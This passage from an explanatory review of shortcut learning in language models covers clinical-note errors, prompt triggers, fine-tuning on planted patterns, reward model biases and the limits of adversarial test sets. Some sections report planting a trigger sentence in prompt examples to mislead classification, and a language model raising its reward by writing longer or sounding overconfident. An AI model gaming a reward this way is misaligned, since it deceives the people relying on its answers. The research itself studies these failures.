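|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 66.2 | 28.8 | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 34.7 |
| Warning against assumptions | 40.7 | 5.4 | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 6.8 | 27.0 |

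All four changes prevented many false reports. But the examples and the warning helped both groups by similar amounts, so the gap stayed almost as large as before. They seem to have made the model more cautious overall without much reducing its reliance on alcohol use as a cue. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap the most. Fine-tuning also helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose false-report rate for notes with alcohol use fell from 73.1% to 32.4%.

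The errors affected men more than women. With the plain instruction, the rate for notes with alcohol use was 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women, but for notes without alcohol use it was about 29% for both.

### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means learning a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Examples reduced the errors in the clinical notes, but they can also introduce a shortcut. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* with reviews that models had to classify as positive or negative.

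1. They put four labelled reviews in the prompt and added a trigger to the end of those with one of the labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
2. They added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these reviews with its ordinary accuracy.

The table shows the results on one set of film reviews for OPT, a family of models from 2022.

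| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Fall with trigger word (points) | Fall with trigger sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Adding the trigger to the prompt but not to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than five points, so the trigger had not just made the examples harder to understand.

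In a prompt with eight examples, putting a trigger in one example did more damage than putting it in four. Triggers were most effective at the end of the text. A writing style, such as imitation Shakespeare, could also act as a trigger.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their results on film reviews support this, but on a set of product reviews the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's score by 35 points and the score of each smaller OPT model by at least 49. Song and colleagues report the same trend from several other studies. They suggest that larger models are better at learning a new link between inputs and labels from the prompt, which would apply to accidental links as well as intended ones. This ability is usually an advantage, but in Tang and colleagues' prompts the trigger did predict the label, and the only reason to ignore it came from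 the meaning of the task.

### Fine-tuning after pre-training

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for this additional training.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
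- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) works from single answers marked as good or bad.

They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested Llama models of three sizes on examples without that restriction. The table shows average accuracy for five of the nine patterns, first with 10% and then with 90%.

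| Task and planted pattern | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answers come late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
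| Documents, the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, with SFT better for questions about documents and the other two better for maths. However, SFT had the largest falls in the table. DPO's results hardly changed with any of these patterns, possibly because DPO had changed the models very little. SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one at 0.000003. The study also did not compare these models with ones trained on clean data. The results therefore do not show that learning from preferences protects a model from shortcuts.

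A nearly perfect pattern can reduce accuracy far more. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small instruction-following models on film reviews in which capital letters indicated the sentiment. When the pattern held in 99% of the training examples, accuracy on reviews without the cue was 49.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and 60.2% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% after training without the pattern. Both models learned the shortcut even though they were already capable language models before fine-tuning.

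### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to choose the longer answer in the comparisons, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, and the language model can raise its score by writing more.

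Length is one of several known cues that can influence reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. Reward models may also favour answers that agree with the user's opinions.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to more than twice its length. An older model chose correctly no more often than chance when the lengths were similar, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the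 preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Even wrong answers scored higher when stated confidently than when hedged, so training on these scores could make a language model sound more certain than it should.

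Explanatory comments can influence how a reward model judges code. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, gave an older public reward model pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty. It chose the correct program 61.5% of the time when only that program had comments, and 50.7% of the time when only the faulty one did. The model judged code poorly in both cases, but the placement of comments changed its accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

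#### A bias-only model for length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapted the bias product to reward models. Their main model has 7 billion parameters, and their bias-only model has 560 million. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the combined score is

*r̂*(*x*, *y*) = softmax(log *r*_main(*x*, *y*) + log *r*_bias(*x*, *y*))

Both models train together, using their combined scores in the loss above. The small model has a higher learning rate, which should favour simple patterns. Shen and colleagues also add random noise to its word vectors. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but not its length, so length is one of the few things the small model can still use. After training, Shen and colleagues discard the small model, as in Clark and colleagues' method, and use the main model to train the language model.

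In a sample of 4,000, an ordinary reward model gave clearly higher scores to longer answers, while the main model's scores varied less with length. But because nothing restricts the small model to learning about length, it could also learn simple signs of a good answer. The main model would then be less likely to learn those signs, as happened when Sanh and colleagues made their weak learner too large.

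In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover the features that matter without anyone naming the shortcut in advance. It does this by finding what many human judges have in common. One assumption is that no irrelevant feature influences every judge. If all the judges prefer longer answers, for example, the method will treat length as part of quality.

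#### What a length penalty changed

Reducing one cue can increase another in reward models too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a length penalty that subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
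| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change. The model may have cut hedges because they take up space and reward models already score them lower. That would explain the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy.

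Lamparth and colleagues also proved that testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The outcome depends on the answers a language model learns to write, which may be unlike any in the test. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward, then measuring its accuracy, the length of its answers, its confidence and its tendency to agree with the user. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such preferences, and none reported enough of these measurements to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

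## What a robustness test does and does not show

People often draw three conclusions from robustness tests that usually go further than the results justify. When a score falls, they conclude that models do not understand language. When a score on adversarially collected data is low, they conclude that the model has little ability. When a score recovers after retraining, they conclude that the model is now robust.

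### Old failures and current models

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems sound less capable than they are. His main example is that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's study as evidence about neural language models in general after BERT and XLNet had done much better on the study's AddSent test.

One paper Bowman criticises is Linzen (2020), *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, which argues that the behaviour of current deep learning systems on cases unlike their training data is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". He objects that evidence from 2017 models cannot support a claim about 2020 systems.

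The objection is only partly fair. The other study Linzen cites for the sentence, McCoy and colleagues' HANS, tested BERT. BERT was about a year and a half old when Linzen wrote, so the evidence was fairly recent, although RoBERTa had already appeared and does better on HANS. Linzen also acknowledges that BERT can learn to use word order when its training data include enough examples that require it.

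Bowman's broader evidence is that papers about models' weaknesses often appear years after the models they study. He took a random sample of ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a conference on language processing. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median time from a model's release to the paper was nearly three years. A similar check of another conference later that year found a lag of two years.

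Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, and that older models let researchers check whether they can reproduce known effects. But newer models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa run with almost the same code as BERT, so adding one to a study would often have been easy, and it could have changed the conclusions. On one test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

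Reports of failure also go out of date faster than reports of success, because developers try to keep what worked in the last model and fix what did not. Bowman thinks ignoring this does practical harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

However, Jia and Liang were also testing an evaluation method, and that part of their result does not depend on the age of the models. They concluded that standard evaluation is "overly lenient" on models that rely on superficial cues. The BiDAF ensemble's failure under AddSent is enough to prove that a model can score high on SQuAD while relying heavily on word matching. Better models do not remove the problem, because a random split leaves the same artefacts in the training and test data. Linzen therefore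 recommends that experts write test sets to specify what a competent speaker should do, and that nobody fine-tune models on them.

This reply shows that an ordinary test score is not enough evidence of understanding. It does not show that a particular new model with a high score relies on a shortcut, because that requires testing the model itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran such tests on models from 2026 and still concluded cautiously that keeping a good score on damaged text "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model".

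What a robustness test shows about understanding also depends on what "understand" means. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds the argument convincing under that definition, but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will do on tasks that involve only language. A translation program that had learned a detailed internal model of the world entirely from text would still count as working without meaning. In this sense of the word, neither a 40-point drop under AddSent nor a full recovery would be evidence about whether a model understands.

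### Test sets made from a model's own errors

In adversarial data collection, people interact with a model and write new examples intended to make it fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI this way over three rounds (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019).

1. A worker receives a passage and a label, writes a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately sees the model's prediction.
2. If the model predicts the label correctly, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
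3. If the model is wrong, two other workers check the label, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. Only confirmed errors can enter the test set. The examples that the model got right go into the training data.

The first-round model, a BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 91.3% on SNLI and 0% on the first-round test set, which contains only examples it got wrong. But it had predicted the label workers intended for about 70% of the hypotheses they wrote to mislead it, and only 18% of the hypotheses were confirmed errors.

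Bowman points out that anyone can build a test set on which a model scores zero, as long as the model makes some errors. Suppose one model gets 90% of the workers' attempts right and another gets 99% right. Collecting 1,000 errors takes about 10,000 attempts against the first model and 100,000 against the second, but both score 0% on the resulting test sets, so only the number of attempts distinguishes them. Nie and colleagues do report this kind of information. Between the first and second rounds, the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4, and the share of confirmed errors fell from 18% to 8%.

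Even a careful human annotator could score 0% on a test made of selected examples. Many disagreements about NLI labels are differences of judgement rather than mistakes, so the annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority, and a test could consist of only those cases.

#### Separating selection from difficulty

A model could score low on such a test because the questions were selected for a model's errors or because workers tried to write hard questions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated the two causes with a randomised experiment. They randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages or questions about the same passages with a bonus for each one that misled BERT. They then built three test sets from the passages on which at least one question had misled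 BERT, with equal numbers of questions from each passage. The table gives exact-match scores for models trained on an existing dataset of questions about similar passages.

| Test questions | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Development set of the existing dataset | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| New, by ordinary workers | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| New, by adversarial workers, chosen at random | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| New, by adversarial workers, only those that misled BERT | 0.0 | 7.3 |

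BERT scored only about three points lower on the questions the workers wrote to mislead it than on ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered its score by another 30 points. The largest fall, of about 41 points, occurred without any adversarial writing. It probably reflects differences between the old and new questions and the choice of passages on which BERT was known to have failed.

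RoBERTa's 7.3% suggests that the questions have something in common besides one model's chance errors. But Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found in *Beat the AI* that some of the effect is due to chance. They collected questions that misled BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, then retrained each model on the same data with a different random seed. On the questions that had misled the original version, the exact-match score rose from zero to 10.7% for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa.

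The highest realistic score on these questions is also well below 100%. Non-expert readers matched the reference answer on 59–64% of the test questions, even though Bartolo and colleagues had removed every question that all three checkers failed to answer.

#### Comparing models on the same errors

If absolute scores mean little, researchers might still use an adversarial test set to rank models, but the ranking depends on which model the workers were trying to mislead. The next table shows the accuracy of two models that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI.

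| Test set | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| ANLI round 1, collected against BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| ANLI round 2, collected against RoBERTa | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| ANLI round 3, collected against RoBERTa | 28.8 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa is the better model on MNLI and appears far better on the first round, but it comes second on the other two. It was at a disadvantage on those rounds even though it was similar, but not identical, to the models used to collect them, which had additional training data.

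In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to filter easy examples out of test sets. They found that the stronger the filtering model, the worse all the evaluated models did on the remaining examples. In smaller experiments on ANLI and a similar question-answering dataset, performance dropped more for the model used to collect the examples than for the others. Comparisons are therefore fairest between models that differ from the collection model by about the same amount.

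### Recovery on a known pattern

Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF recovered on AddSent but failed when they moved the distractor and changed the fake answers. Questions that crowdworkers write to fool a model are much more varied than AddSent's sentences, so training on them might help on a wider range of tests.

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions mostly helped on other adversarial data. RoBERTa scored six to nine points higher on Bartolo and colleagues' test sets when trained on questions that had misled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six of them. On SQuAD, for example, BERT's exact-match score was 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on randomly chosen adversarial ones,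 and 42.6% after training on only those that had misled it. The differences were smaller when the researchers added the new questions to existing training data instead of using them alone.

Adding ANLI to the training data hardly changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on sets that each target one weakness. Training on ANLI as well raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Accuracy changed by half a point or less on the sets for negation and word overlap, the two best-known shortcuts in NLI. The crowdworkers who wrote ANLI may have caused this pattern, because more than 30% of the examples in the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities.

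#### Contrast sets

Most challenge sets test for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general test, in which a dataset's creators make small edits to test examples that usually change the correct answer. In one example, a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the model must decide which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order but leaves every other word in place, so a model that relies on those other words will probably repeat its old answer.

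AddSent does nearly the opposite, because it keeps the correct answer the same and tries to change the model's answer. People also edit contrast sets without using a model, which avoids scores that are zero by design. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and estimate that one person can produce about 1,000 examples in a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original test sets.

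Some robustness tests also measure consistency, which counts a group of edited examples as correct only if the model gets every one right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all of a group of four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Consistency scores should therefore be compared with other consistency scores, ideally including people's, and not with ordinary accuracy.

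Failure on a contrast set shows that the model's decision rule is wrong near the original example, but a pass does not show that the rule is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues point out that challenge sets, distractor tests and ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

#### New text for SQuAD models

Robustness to adversarial text is different from robustness to text that nobody designed to be difficult. To test the latter, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the original SQuAD procedure with new passages from four sources and tested more than 100 existing models. For comparison, the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set themselves. The table shows how many F1 points the models and the researchers lost relative to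 SQuAD.

| Source of the new passages | Average of all models | BERT-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

An old worry about SQuAD was that researchers, after years of comparing models on the same test questions, might have ended up choosing models that happened to suit those questions. If so, scores on new questions from the same source should have dropped more for later models than for earlier ones, but in the Wikipedia test they did not.

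The losses on Reddit posts and product reviews must come mainly from the text, since the procedure for writing questions was the same. Miller and colleagues could not identify which features of the text caused them. Differences in the types of answer, for instance, would explain only two or three of the 14 points lost on Reddit. Clark and colleagues' method would be hard to apply here, because nobody has identified a pattern for the bias-only model to learn.

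Models that did better on SQuAD also did better on the new text. SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation between models on product reviews, and each additional point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.4 more points on the reviews. Much of the progress on SQuAD therefore carried over to other writing. The researchers also ran AddSent on the same models, and SQuAD scores accounted for only 73% of the variation in those results. A model's resistance to distractors is thus partly separate from its ability to handle new text, so the two need to be tested separately.

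There were exceptions even on ordinary text. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score but lost nearly ten points on newspaper articles. These tests would also miss any shortcut that depends on how workers phrase questions, because workers wrote all the new questions under the original instructions.

### Points lost and share kept

Two people with the same scores can disagree about which model is more robust if they measure the drop in performance differently. The table uses three of the models that Jia and Liang tested with AddSent. The error is 100 minus the F1 score.

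| Model | Original F1 | AddSent F1 | Points lost | Share of F1 kept | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 46% | 1.5 times |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 59% | 2.5 times |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 | 40.7 | 48% | 2.9 times |

Under AddSent, logistic regression loses the fewest F1 points and its error grows the least, but the Mnemonic Reader keeps a larger share of its score and has twice the F1 of logistic regression. Counting points lost favours weak models, since a model with an F1 of 20 cannot lose more than 20 points.

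The share of accuracy a model keeps avoids this problem, but it includes accuracy the model could get by guessing, which matters when guessing earns a substantial score. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on a task with three equally common labels, it has kept 67% of its accuracy but only 47% of its accuracy above chance (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *R*).

Robustness is clearest to compare between models that start from the same score. The Mnemonic Reader and jNet are only 0.1 points apart on the original questions but 8.7 points apart under AddSent, so the Mnemonic Reader is more robust to these distractors by every measure in the table. Models with different starting scores can be compared using a reference line. Miller and colleagues plotted scores on new test sets against SQuAD scores and fitted a straight line, which shows how well a model with a given SQuAD score usually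 does on the new tests. A model well above the line is unusually robust for its SQuAD score.

### What to report

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. Claims of success should include much the same information.

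- **Model and date.** The claim should name the model, its release date and the data used to train it.
- **Shift.** "Robust to distribution shift" is too vague when the same models lose 4 points on newspaper articles and 17 on product reviews. If people selected examples because a model failed, the number of attempts belongs in the claim too.
- **Human check.** People should answer the same altered examples, selected in the same way. Otherwise a fall could mean that the questions became ambiguous.
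- **Selection data.** Readers need to know which data the researchers used to choose settings. Clark and colleagues chose their entropy penalty on test data and disclosed it. Three models in Miller and colleagues' collection had trained directly on SQuAD's development set, which made their scores on it meaningless.
- **Clean score.** The same model's score on unaltered data shows whether it became more robust or just better or worse in general.

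A complete claim about the Mnemonic Reader could be: "In 2017, a single Mnemonic Reader trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 78.5 on 1,000 development questions. Its F1 fell to 56.0 when Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen distractor sentence to the end of each paragraph for which they had an approved one. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on the same test. Nobody had used the distractors to train or tune the model."
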